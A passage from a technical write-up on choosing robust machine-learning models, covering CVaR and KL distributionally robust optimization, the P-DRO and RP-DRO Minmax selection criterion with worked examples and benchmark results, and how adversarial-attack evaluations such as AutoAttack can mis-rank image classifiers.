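Two more invented models, C and D, illustrate this on the same 10,000 examples. C makes 200 errors, all in the minority of 500. D makes 300 errors, spread evenly. At $\alpha=0.05$, the 0-1 CVaR is 0.40 for C and 0.60 for D, so the rule picks C. The bound is exact for C, which is wrong on 40% of the minority, but 20 times too high for D, which is wrong on only 3% of it. The bound is tightest for models whose errors all fall in one group, the models a developer most wants to avoid.

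In the CelebA study, CVaR was not even a guaranteed upper bound on the loss of the smallest groups. The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, and $\alpha$ was 20%. CVaR at this level averages the highest 4,000 or so losses among the 19,867 validation images. The estimated 170 blond men in the validation set could make up only about 4% of those images, even if the model got every one of them wrong. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.85% would restore the guarantee, but CVaR would then average only the 170 highest losses. A model with 95% accuracy gets roughly 1,000 images wrong, so the 170 with the highest losses need not be the blond men.

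### Outliers

Many of the examples with the highest losses may be outliers, such as images with a wrong label. Suppose 1% of the validation labels are wrong, and two models both classify every example correctly. The first gives its predictions a probability of 99.9% and the second 90%. The first model has the lower average log loss, 0.07 compared with 0.13, but its loss on each mislabelled example is 6.9, while the second model's is 2.3. At $\alpha=0.05$, mislabelled examples make up a fifth of the tail, and CVaR is 1.38 for the first model and 0.54 for the second. Choosing the model with the lower CVaR therefore selects the less confident one, solely because of the labelling errors.

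A KL adversary can react even more strongly, because it weights each example in proportion to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\gamma$ depends on the radius. With $\gamma=1$, an example with a loss of 6.9 gets about 1,000 times the weight of an example with zero loss.

Zhai and colleagues studied how outliers affect training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than ERM, and their accuracy jumped between epochs. Both became stable after the researchers removed 1,000 examples with high losses under ordinary training. This alone doesn't show that those examples were outliers, since removing the hardest examples would probably steady a robust method anyway. A more informative test was to flip 20% of the remaining labels at random, which made ERM slightly worse but both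 robust methods much worse. The experiment concerns training rather than selection, but a worst-case validation score also puts its weight on high-loss examples.

CVaR-DORO discards the highest losses, which protects against mislabelled examples but risks discarding a small group. Half a percent of CelebA's validation set is 99 images, more than half the likely number of blond men in it. If a model does badly on blond men, discarding the highest losses may remove much of the evidence.

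No rule that uses only the losses can avoid this problem. Zhai and colleagues prove this with a choice between two models. For example, suppose the first model has no loss on 99% of the data and a loss of 5 on the remaining 1%, while the second has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. At $\alpha=0.05$, CVaR is 1.0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. If the 1% are real cases, the second model has the better worst case. If they are contamination, the first model is better because it has no loss on the real data. The validation losses are identical in both situations, so any rule that uses only these losses must choose wrongly in one of them.

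### Whether any group-blind rule can do better

In the same appendix, Zhai and colleagues make the stronger claim that the theorem implies no group-blind rule can be provably better than selection by average accuracy. For any such rule, the data can be divided into groups so that the selected model does no better on its worst group than the model with the highest average accuracy does on its own.

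This is true, but easy to prove, because a single group containing all the data is enough. Other divisions give a larger gap between the models. B makes 200 more errors than A, so B gets at least 200 examples wrong that A gets right. If 200 of these form one group and all other examples form another, B's worst-group accuracy is zero and A's is 91.8%.

The argument applies equally against average accuracy. In the minority, A makes 350 errors and B makes 100, so B gets at least 250 examples right that A gets wrong. If 250 of these form a group, A's worst-group accuracy is zero and B's is 89.7%. So no rule, including average accuracy, is guaranteed to work for all possible groups, and the argument gives no reason to prefer A.

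When nothing is known about the groups, the model with the lowest average error also minimizes the highest error rate that a group could have. If a group can be any set of examples that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, that rate is $\min\{1, e/\alpha\}$, where $e$ is the model's average error. This favours A over B only if $\alpha$ is above 8%, because either model could be wrong on every member of a smaller group.

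The claim's weak point is its assumption that a group can be any set of examples, even one chosen to contain a particular model's errors. Real groups usually exist before the model does, and their members share something, such as a background or a dialect. Assuming that groups are like this limits how the adversary can distribute its weight, which can change the ranking.

Hu and colleagues propose such a limit. As in Group DRO, the adversary may change only the proportions of known categories, but here a radius also limits how far it can change them. For a chi-squared ball without the factor of one half and a moderate radius $\delta$, the worst-case error becomes

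$$e+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(e_z-e)^2}$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of category $z$ and $e_z$ is the model's error rate in it. The second term measures how unevenly the model's errors fall across the categories. With the majority and the minority as categories, this unevenness is 0.142 for A and 0.023 for B. B therefore has the lower worst-case error once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.028, which is enough to raise the minority's share from 5% to about 8.7%.

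In the experiments, training against this adversary usually lowered the matching worst-case error but raised the average error. On a letter-recognition dataset with the classes as categories, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% for ERM to 22.5%, while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a satellite-image dataset, the worst-case error did not fall at all. Training and testing used the same categories and radius, so the gains apply only to the shift the developer specified.

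Randomized models avoid the theorem without any assumption about groups. *Boosted CVaR Classification* describes five models, each 90% accurate, of which at least four are right on every example. If the system picks one model at random for each prediction, no example has an expected loss above 0.2. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is then 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model, while average accuracy is still 90%. A majority vote would do even better here, since it would always be right. Randomizing creates a new model, though, so it does not help a developer choose between A and B as they stand.

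That choice requires restricting the adversary. If the data have no categories that can be used for this, the developer can allow only reweightings that a parametric model can express, or only those that depend on the inputs and not on the labels.

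## Using learned adversaries to choose between models

Using a neural network as the adversary limits the possible reweightings to those the network can express. Michel and colleagues built their 2021 method, parametric DRO (P-DRO), on this restriction. They train a classifier and an adversary together, then use the saved adversaries to decide which classifier to keep. Their selection rule, the Minmax criterion, needs validation examples but no group labels.

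### How P-DRO works

The adversary in P-DRO is a generative model with parameters $\psi$, which assigns a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to every possible example. For text, it is a language model that reads a marker for the label and then predicts the sentence word by word. Michel and colleagues fit the adversary to the training data before robust training begins. They use this fitted model, $q_{\psi_0}$, in place of the true training distribution, whose probabilities are unknown.

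During training, the adversary shifts probability towards examples on which the classifier has a high loss. The likelihood ratio measures the shift:

$$r_\psi(x,y)=\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}$$

P-DRO multiplies the classifier's loss on each real training example by this ratio. All ratios start at 1, so the first step is the same as in ERM. Reweighting real examples, rather than generating new ones, keeps the classifier from learning from any nonsense the adversary might produce, but it also means the adversary cannot test the classifier on anything missing from the data. Later methods are designed to remove this limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) trains against diffusion models, which can generate inputs unlike those in the training set.

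Training the adversary is harder, because maximizing the reweighted loss directly is unstable and no simple procedure keeps a language model within a fixed KL distance of the data. Michel and colleagues therefore train the adversary to match the training data with each example weighted by $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss. The weights of an unrestricted KL adversary would have the same form. The temperature $\tau$ is a hyperparameter that controls how sharply the weights rise with the loss. At their usual setting of 0.01, a difference of 0.1 in loss changes an example's target weight by a factor of about 22,000. An adversary that matched this target would put almost all its weight on a few examples. The trained adversary doesn't match it, because its network can express only some reweightings and takes just one small step for each step of the classifier.

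On an artificial problem with two groups in a ratio of 1 to 50, direct maximization without a KL limit gave a worst-group accuracy of 49.9%, about the same as ERM. An explicit limit raised it to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. The substitute objective reached 64.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

No general theorem guarantees that training two networks simultaneously will converge to a solution. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) lists P-DRO among the games that can have a hidden convex–concave structure, which makes convergence easier to prove, but only under suitable regularization. The classifier therefore may not improve from one checkpoint to the next, so the choice of checkpoint matters.

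### The Minmax criterion step by step

The criterion works as follows.

1. Save the classifier $\theta_t$ and the adversary $\psi_t$ at each of $T$ checkpoints. With the starting adversary $\psi_0$, this gives $T+1$ adversaries.
2. For each adversary, compute the likelihood ratio of every validation example. Estimate the adversary's KL divergence from the data as the average of $r\log r$.
3. Discard every adversary whose estimate exceeds $\log 10$, about 2.3.
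4. For every classifier and remaining adversary, compute the reweighted loss over the validation examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, where each $z_i$ is an input with its label
$$L(\theta,\psi)=\frac{r_\psi(z_1)\,\ell(z_1;\theta)+\dots+r_\psi(z_n)\,\ell(z_n;\theta)}{n}$$
5. Take each classifier's highest loss over the remaining adversaries, and keep the classifier for which this number is lowest.

The KL filter in the third step is necessary because the temperature only discourages large shifts during training. If an adversary puts all its weight evenly on a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its KL divergence is $\log(1/\alpha)$, so a threshold of $\log 10$ allows it to single out any tenth of the data. Michel and colleagues chose this value from experiments on one dataset, where thresholds from $\log 5$ to $\log 20$ all seemed to work. Adversaries with a high learning rate were more sensitive to the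 threshold.

Researchers had already compared generative adversarial networks (GANs) in a similar way. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks* (2016) compared two GANs by testing each one's images on the other's discriminator. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) extended this to tournaments between checkpoints from runs with different seeds, hyperparameters and architectures.

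### Why a fixed pool can disagree with average error

Models A and B from the invented case illustrate the criterion. A makes 800 errors, 350 of them on the 500 minority examples, while B makes 1,000 errors, 100 of them on the minority. Suppose we have five adversaries from training, and one of them gives half its weight to a set of 500 majority examples on which A makes 50 errors and B makes 300. The losses in the table are 0-1 losses.

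| Adversary | KL | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting adversary, all weights 1 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| Minority gets 20% of the weight | 0.14 | 0.178 | 0.116 |
| Minority gets 50% of the weight | 0.83 | 0.374 | 0.147 |
| Set of 500 majority examples gets 50% | 0.83 | 0.089 | 0.337 |
| Minority gets all the weight | 3.00 | discarded | discarded |
| Highest remaining loss | | 0.374 | 0.337 |

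Minmax selects B, while average error would select A. Because the minority makes up less than a tenth of the data, the filter removes the last adversary, even though that adversary isolates the group that matters here. An adversary within the filter's limit can still give the minority about 88% of the weight.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the worst-case reweighting is recomputed for each model. An adversary restricted only by the filter's limit could place about 97% of the weight on A's errors and 100% on B's, so A would again rank first. The saved adversaries use the same weights for both models and could not single out either model's errors. Each row of the table therefore gives error rates on one fixed distribution, which depend on where a model's errors fall as well as how many there are.

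This also works without a neural adversary. Michel and colleagues (2022) applied Minmax to ordinary KL DRO, using the weights its own adversary had produced, and report that this selected more robust models than average validation accuracy did. Fixing the pool of reweightings is enough to stop Minmax from being equivalent to average error, but it could still rank models badly if the reweightings are poorly chosen.

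The choice in the table depends on the one adversary that gives the minority half the weight. Without it, A's highest loss would be 0.178 and B's would still be 0.337, so Minmax would select A. The criterion works only if training happens to produce an adversary that exposes the relevant weakness.

### What the maximum leaves out

Apart from sampling error, a properly weighted pool can only understate the worst case, because its maximum is taken over just a few of the reweightings that the KL limit allows. In the table, the pool's maximum for B is 0.337, while the true maximum over the KL ball is 1. The shortfall can differ between models because each saved adversary was trained against the weaknesses of one classifier at one stage of training. A later classifier may have corrected those weaknesses and developed another that no adversary in the pool targets.

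A more powerful generative model does not remove the problem. In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) describe a newer method that works with any generator that can produce samples. They note that the method's search for an adversary generally ends at an approximate stationary point, where small changes no longer help, rather than at a certified worst case.

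P-DRO's weights can make losses too high or too low. The likelihood ratios in a proper reweighting average 1, but P-DRO computes them by dividing the probabilities from two imperfect language models, so their average over the validation set can be above or below 1. If an adversary's ratios average 1.2, every model's loss against it is 20% too high. This doesn't change the order of the models against that adversary, but it can change which adversary determines the maximum. If the fourth adversary in the table had weights 20% too large, B's loss against it would rise from 0.337 to 0.404. B's maximum would then exceed A's 0.374, and Minmax would switch to A.

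Wrongly scaled weights can also cause errors in the KL filter. If the adversary that isolates the minority had weights half as large as they should be, its estimated KL divergence would fall from 3.0 to about 1.15, and it would pass the filter. Dividing each adversary's weights by their average on the validation set would remove both errors.

### Saving memory with Greedy-Minmax

The full criterion requires keeping $T$ classifiers and $T+1$ adversaries. Greedy-Minmax keeps only the best classifier so far. At each new checkpoint, it evaluates that classifier and the latest one against all adversaries seen so far, and discards the worse one. It can store only the old adversaries' weights on the validation examples, since the comparison requires nothing else from them.

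According to Michel and colleagues, Greedy-Minmax stores $2d_{\text{model}}+T\,n$ numbers, while the full criterion stores $T(d_{\text{model}}+d_{\text{adv}})$. Here $d_{\text{model}}$ and $d_{\text{adv}}$ are the parameter counts of the model and the adversary, $T$ is the number of checkpoints, and $n$ is the number of validation examples. With 100 million parameters in each network, 50 checkpoints and 10,000 validation examples, Greedy-Minmax stores about 200 million numbers and the full criterion 10 billion.

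The drawback of this saving is that the greedy rule cannot bring back a classifier it has discarded. Suppose the first classifier has a loss of 0.30 and the second 0.25, so the rule drops the first. A third adversary then raises the second classifier's loss to 0.50 but would raise the first's only to 0.35. If the third classifier has a loss of 0.40, the greedy rule keeps it, whereas the full criterion would choose the first.

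### Comparing separate training runs

For hyperparameters, Michel and colleagues use the same idea on two models from different runs. Let $\Psi_1$ and $\Psi_2$ be the sets of adversaries saved in the two runs. The rule puts them together and keeps

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta\in\{\theta_1,\theta_2\}}\;\max_{\psi\in\Psi_1\cup\Psi_2} L(\theta,\psi)$$

Pooling means that each model is also evaluated against the adversaries from the other run. Without it, a model could score well just because it trained against a weak adversary.

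With more than two models, however, these comparisons can form a cycle in which every model loses to another. Suppose three invented models, X, Y and Z, each have one adversary.

| | X's adversary | Y's adversary | Z's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loss of Y | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss of Z | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When X is compared with Y, the pool contains only their two adversaries. X's highest loss is 0.3 and Y's is 0.4, so X wins. By the same reasoning, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A developer who compares two of the models and then compares the winner with the third always ends up with the third, so the order of the comparisons determines which model is chosen.

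Evaluating every model against a common pool of adversaries removes the cycle. Each model's highest loss against the three adversaries is 0.4, so the models tie. In general, a common pool gives each model a single score, so the comparisons cannot form a cycle. The ranking still depends on the pool, because a fourth run can add an adversary that changes the order of the first three models.

In related work on comparing AI agents, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that methods that assume a consistent ranking give misleading results when the underlying preferences actually cycle. Here, however, the true order cannot cycle, because a model's worst-case loss over one fixed uncertainty set is a single number. X, Y and Z appear to form a cycle only because each pair is compared on a different test.

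Another weakness of common test sets is that redundant tasks can distort an average. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) addresses this with a weighted average that does not change when someone adds copies of a task. Minmax has this property automatically, because a second copy of an adversary cannot change a maximum. This is useful because adversaries from neighbouring checkpoints are likely to be similar.

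### The version with direct likelihood ratios

P-DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, and in trials on images such models were too slow. Ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO), which Michel and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns the likelihood ratio directly. The adversary is an ordinary network that takes an example and its label and returns a number $f_\psi(x,y)$. The example's weight is proportional to $\exp(f_\psi(x,y))$, normalized over the current batch, the small set of examples that training processes together. The weights in a batch therefore always have the same sum, so the adversary cannot raise the loss by increasing them all. A penalty on the KL divergence limits how unequal the weights become.

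Batch normalization of this kind fails if batches are too small. Suppose an adversary puts weight only on a group that makes up 5% of the data. About 81% of batches of four examples would contain no member of that group, and the normalization would shift the group's weight to other examples. With batches of 64, this would happen only about 4% of the time. In tests on film reviews, worst-group accuracy was 37.5% with batches of 4 and between 41% and 45% with batches of 16 or more.

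Michel and colleagues also tried a penalty that only encourages the weights to average 1. When they chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, the best setting of this penalty did as well as batch normalization. When they chose by Minmax, batch normalization did slightly better. This small difference is what one would expect if wrongly scaled weights interfere with selection.

RP-DRO's version of Minmax keeps the $\log 10$ filter but replaces the training loss with the 0-1 loss, which consistently gave better results in preliminary experiments. A plausible reason is that the 0-1 loss ignores how confident a model is in its mistakes. The substitution is useful only because the pool is fixed.

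### Results on BiasedSST

The most direct test of Minmax uses BiasedSST, which Michel and colleagues made from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones in the training and validation sets. A classifier can reach about 95% average accuracy by looking only for this word, but it will misclassify every positive review that begins with "so", which make up about 2.5% of the data.

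In the first comparison, they trained P-DRO with one configuration for 50 epochs and used different rules to choose the checkpoint. In the second, they used the rules to choose among seven configurations. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the validation set, with standard deviations across runs.

| Selection rule | Choosing a checkpoint | Choosing hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 12.2 |
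| Minmax without KL filter | 25.2 ± 13.0 | 28.6 ± 12.4 |
| Minmax with KL filter | 31.3 ± 10.1 | 35.7 ± 11.5 |
| Greedy-Minmax with KL filter | 32.2 ± 11.2 | not tested |
| Oracle (worst-group accuracy) | 51.0 ± 5.0 | 38.3 ± 13.0 |

Minmax is clearly better than average error for choosing a checkpoint. In every run, average error selected a classifier that got every review in its worst group wrong. Minmax with the filter reached 31.3% accuracy, with a standard error of about 4.5 points if there were five runs, as in the main experiment. Minmax also clearly fell short of the oracle. Greedy-Minmax was 19 points below it, a gap of more than three standard errors.

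The smaller differences are uncertain. The filter raised the result by six points, but the standard error of that difference is about seven if the two sets of results are independent. Both rules chose from the same training runs, so the comparison may be more precise than this, but the published means and deviations don't show how much more. The greedy rule's lead over the full criterion is even less meaningful. The three Minmax averages, 25.22, 31.30 and 32.17 before rounding, equal 29, 36 and 37 divided by 115, as they would if the group had 23 reviews and there were five runs. If so, the greedy rule's lead comes from one more correct answer in one run.

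The oracle's 51.0% is probably inflated, because it comes from the same few reviews that the oracle used to choose the checkpoint.

The hyperparameter results do not establish that Minmax outperforms average error, because the difference is 4.6 points with a standard error of about 7.5 under the same assumptions. Without the filter, Minmax did slightly worse than average error. Its mean and deviation match those of the configuration with the lowest adversary learning rate, so it may have chosen that configuration in every run.

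According to the text, the checkpoint comparison used $k=5$, where $k$ is the number of recent batches over which P-DRO normalizes the adversary's target, but the results match those listed elsewhere for $k=10$. With $k=5$, Greedy-Minmax reached 44.7%, only about six points below the oracle's 50.4%. Across the seven configurations, the gap ranged from about 6 to 19 points, so a single configuration is a poor guide to how much Minmax typically loses.

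The hyperparameter results have a similar problem. An oracle able to choose the configuration with 44.7% should average at least 44.7%, but the table lists 38.3%. The comparison may have covered different configurations from those described in the text, but either way it is weak evidence about choosing hyperparameters.

On the test set, P-DRO with Minmax had a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 2.2% for ERM, 28.1% for KL DRO and 67.7% for Group DRO with group labels. Its average accuracy was 84.2%, about 11 points below ERM's. With a smaller adversary that predicted text much less well, worst-group accuracy was 43.7%. P-DRO evidently does not need an adversary that is a good language model, although, given the variation between runs, this result does not show that weaker language models are better adversaries.

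### Results on toxicity detection

A more realistic test used two collections of tweets. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets in three classes (hate speech, offensive and neither), and FDCL18 has about 100,000 in four. Michel and colleagues grouped the tweets by class and by four varieties of English, including African American and White-aligned English. An automatic classifier assigned the variety, so the groups are approximate. For the test scores, they merged all groups with fewer than 100 examples.

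They trained P-DRO with three adversary learning rates and chose among the resulting models once by Minmax and once by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, averaged over five runs. For P-DRO and KL DRO, the column headed "without labels" gives results for models chosen by Minmax.

| Method | DWMW17, without labels | DWMW17, with labels | FDCL18, without labels | FDCL18, with labels |
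|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| KL DRO | 54.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 43.1 |
| P-DRO | 69.1 | 63.1 | 30.3 | 47.6 |

On DWMW17, P-DRO did better with Minmax than with group labels. The six-point difference is nearly three standard errors, so variation between runs probably does not explain it. Noise in the validation scores of the smallest groups could, since 12 groups share a validation set drawn from a small collection. A mismatch between the groups used for selection and the merged groups used for the test score could also explain the difference. The result does not mean that Minmax contains more information than the labels.

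On FDCL18, using group labels to select models raised P-DRO's result by 17 points, ERM's by 14 and KL DRO's by 26. ERM with label-based selection had a slightly higher average than P-DRO with Minmax, although the difference is within the noise. P-DRO's result had a standard deviation of 10.1 points with Minmax, compared with 4.5 with label-based selection. A developer who could label groups in the validation data would have gained at least as much from doing so as from changing the training method.

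### RP-DRO on four datasets

Michel and colleagues tested RP-DRO on BiasedSST and FDCL18 and on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA. Only Group DRO used group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | ERM | KL DRO | P-DRO | RP-DRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedSST | 2.2 | 28.1 | 35.0 | 50.7 | 67.7 |
| FDCL18 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
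| Waterbirds | 68.3 | 72.2 | not tested | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 43.3 | not tested | 55.8 | 89.2 |

RP-DRO has its largest advantage on FDCL18, where it nearly matches Group DRO and is more consistent than P-DRO. On Waterbirds, its lead over KL DRO is within the noise. On CelebA, it improves on ERM by about 15 points but remains 33 points below Group DRO.

These results do not show how much the new version of Minmax contributed, because RP-DRO changes the adversary's architecture, its training objective, the scaling of its weights and the loss used in selection all at once. Isolating the effect of the selection rule would require applying the old criterion, the new criterion, average error and an oracle to the same saved set of classifiers. The BiasedSST results come closest to such a test, but they concern P-DRO. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the published comparison shows only how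 the whole procedure performed.

### What the learned adversaries emphasize

Minmax needs adversaries that pick out groups rather than isolated difficult examples. Michel and colleagues examined one adversary on the BiasedSST validation set after the first epoch of RP-DRO. In the tenth of reviews it weighted most heavily, 26% were positive reviews beginning with "so". These reviews make up only 2.5% of the data, so the top tenth must have contained nearly all of them. They made up 9% of the tenth with the highest loss, which an unrestricted adversary would emphasize. Some of the other high-loss reviews had doubtful labels, including one marked negative that only described a comedy's subject.

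A test with label noise supports the same conclusion. Each training label had a set probability of being replaced with a random one, so about half of the replaced labels were wrong. At a probability of 0.1, the average test accuracy of KL, chi-squared and CVaR training fell by around 20 points, while RP-DRO's fell by about 5. At a probability of 0.2, Michel (2021) reports in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* that RP-DRO fell from 88.0% to 75.9% and KL DRO from 83.1% to 57.2%.

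These are average accuracies, and Michel notes that the noise did seem to lower RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy. The experiment supports using a neural adversary in training, but it selected checkpoints by worst-group validation accuracy, so it does not test whether Minmax still works when validation labels are wrong.

The advantage depends partly on keeping the adversary from getting too good. In an artificial problem with one common group and one rare group, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take extra steps between updates of a linear classifier. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and it fell further with larger adversaries. Even with a linear adversary, where training can't get stuck in a false solution, it failed to converge at 100 adversary steps per classifier step. When the adversary and classifier took equal numbers of steps, training reliably produced a classifier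 with the same accuracy on both groups.

The lag between adversary and classifier is a disadvantage when selecting models. An adversary that stops well short of the worst case can help a classifier learn about a neglected group, but it is a lenient test of robustness. If every run in a comparison used such adversaries, a model could get a low Minmax score either because it is robust or because no adversary in the pool was tuned to find its weaknesses.

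## Making adversaries strong and fair enough to compare models

The Minmax criterion needs a pool of saved adversaries, but some training methods, such as ERM, produce none. P-DRO produces one at every checkpoint. Suppose model A from the invented case was trained with ERM and model B with P-DRO. The pool then contains only adversaries trained against B. These may expose B's errors in the majority, but none was trained to find A's errors in the minority. A can then rank first because the pool did not test for those errors.

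Testing a model against a pool of permitted adversaries can understate its worst-case loss but, apart from sampling error, can't overstate it. A single adversary can therefore show that model B has a high worst-case loss, but ranking model A above B also requires good reason to think that no permitted adversary, in the pool or not, does as much damage to A.

The search against A can fail for three reasons. The adversary may be too weak for A, for example because its own training gets stuck. It may have learned another model's weaknesses and transfer poorly to A. Or the developer may have tried fewer adversaries against A than against B.

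### Weak attacks on image classifiers

Researchers met these problems early in image classification. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an image, called a perturbation, that makes the classifier wrong. The perturbation must stay within a size limit. An L∞ limit applies to the largest change in any pixel value, and an L2 limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. In this field, robust accuracy means the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It differs from worst-group accuracy because the adversary can change every image slightly but cannot change how often each one occurs.

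*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested 49 models from recent papers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Accuracy was lower than published for 48 of the models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight.

AutoAttack also changed the ranking. Among 25 models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the model with the highest published accuracy under attack fell from 68.7% to 36.5% and ranked 17th. The runner-up fell from 66.9% to 26.9% and ranked 22nd. A 2018 model that used plain adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, lost only three points and rose from 17th to 10th.

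Some attacks had failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. The most popular one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the limit. If the model gives the right label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the difference to zero, the gradient of the log loss vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's raw outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 81.3% on unaltered images, 79.7% under an attack using the log loss, and 40.2% under AutoAttack.

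Croce and Hein therefore added an attack that maximizes a different loss:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw output for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest outputs. Multiplying every output by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets particular wrong classes. Of its other three attacks, one uses the log loss, one searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and one searches at random without gradients.

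An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds, since a single attack can fail completely. On one model, the log-loss attack left accuracy at 89.5% while two of the others reduced it to zero. On another, the smallest-perturbation attack had no effect, random search reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5% because they succeeded on different images.

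Fixed settings also made results comparable. *RoBIC* (2021) notes that an attack's power depends heavily on its parameters, which papers rarely specified. *RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy for each model, since other attacks may be stronger than AutoAttack.

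A fixed suite cannot adapt to each defence, though. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes an influential 2019 checklist, which asks for diverse attacks, convergence checks, and adaptive attacks designed for the model under test. AutoAttack meets the first two requirements, and Croce and Hein themselves recommend it as a minimum.

### Perturbations of other kinds and sizes

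A strong attack can still give a misleading ranking if it covers only one kind of perturbation. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 models and tested them against eight kinds of attack. For each attack, they added up a model's accuracies at six perturbation sizes and divided the total by the best result from adversarial training against that attack. A score of 100 means the model did as well as the best models trained against that attack.

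The table shows some of their results on 100 classes of photographs. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that these models had not trained on, including warping, simulated fog and snow, and changes to the compressed image file.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | L∞ score | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
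| L∞, limit 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Choosing by the L∞ score selects the model trained with a limit of 16. That model does worse on unseen attacks than the model trained with a limit of 4, and 13 points worse than the L2 model. A better search for L∞ perturbations would not have changed this, because the model's weaknesses are to perturbations outside the set being searched. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) had already found that training against warped images can reduce robustness to other perturbations.

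In a later version of the same study, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the suite to nineteen attacks, using eight for the final score and leaving eleven for tuning defences, so developers can adjust their methods without training on the attacks used for scoring. A large network without adversarial training had 0% accuracy under an L∞ attack but averaged 19.2% over the eight unseen attacks. A smaller network trained against L∞ attacks had 38.9% accuracy under the L∞ attack and averaged 10.0% over the unseen ones. Much of this difference may come from the networks themselves. Within the smaller architecture, L∞ training raised the average from 1.6% to 10.0%, and L2 training raised it to 13.9%. A model can therefore have a good average on the unseen attacks without being robust to L∞ attacks, although L∞ training can help.

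Averages can also hide specific failures. The large network's 19.2% average included 39.1% on warped images and 0% on changes to the compressed file. Comparisons of attack success rates between language models have a similar problem, because the ranking can change with the dataset. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), which covers models that make decisions from text and images, the model most vulnerable to common image perturbations on four datasets was the least vulnerable on a fifth.

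More recent work treats the size of the perturbation and the cost of the search as variables. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use attacks that look for the smallest perturbation causing an error. If attack $a$ finds one of size $d_a(x)$ for image $x$, the estimated accuracy at limit $\varepsilon$ is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of images with }\min_{a} d_a(x)>\varepsilon$$

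Adding an attack to the pool can only lower this curve. Scionis and colleagues measure computation in queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the model, and divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks, giving more to those that benefit most. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 because further queries rarely improve their results. They tested their L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, on 13 defences not used in this tuning. These attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on eight defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000, so a model's measured robustness depends on how many queries the attacks use.

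The ranking also depends on the perturbation limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied it beyond RobustBench's standard value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the L2 norm. They propose adding up each model's gap from the best model at every perturbation size and ranking models by the total. This avoids picking one limit, but when each of two models is better at some sizes, the choice between them still depends on the perturbations expected in use.

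### Testing six defences against 432 configurations

A learned adversary must also be tuned. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied this problem in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, using reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. Their agents control simulated robots while an adversary slightly falsifies the sensor readings at every step. An agent's return is the total reward it collects under this attack.

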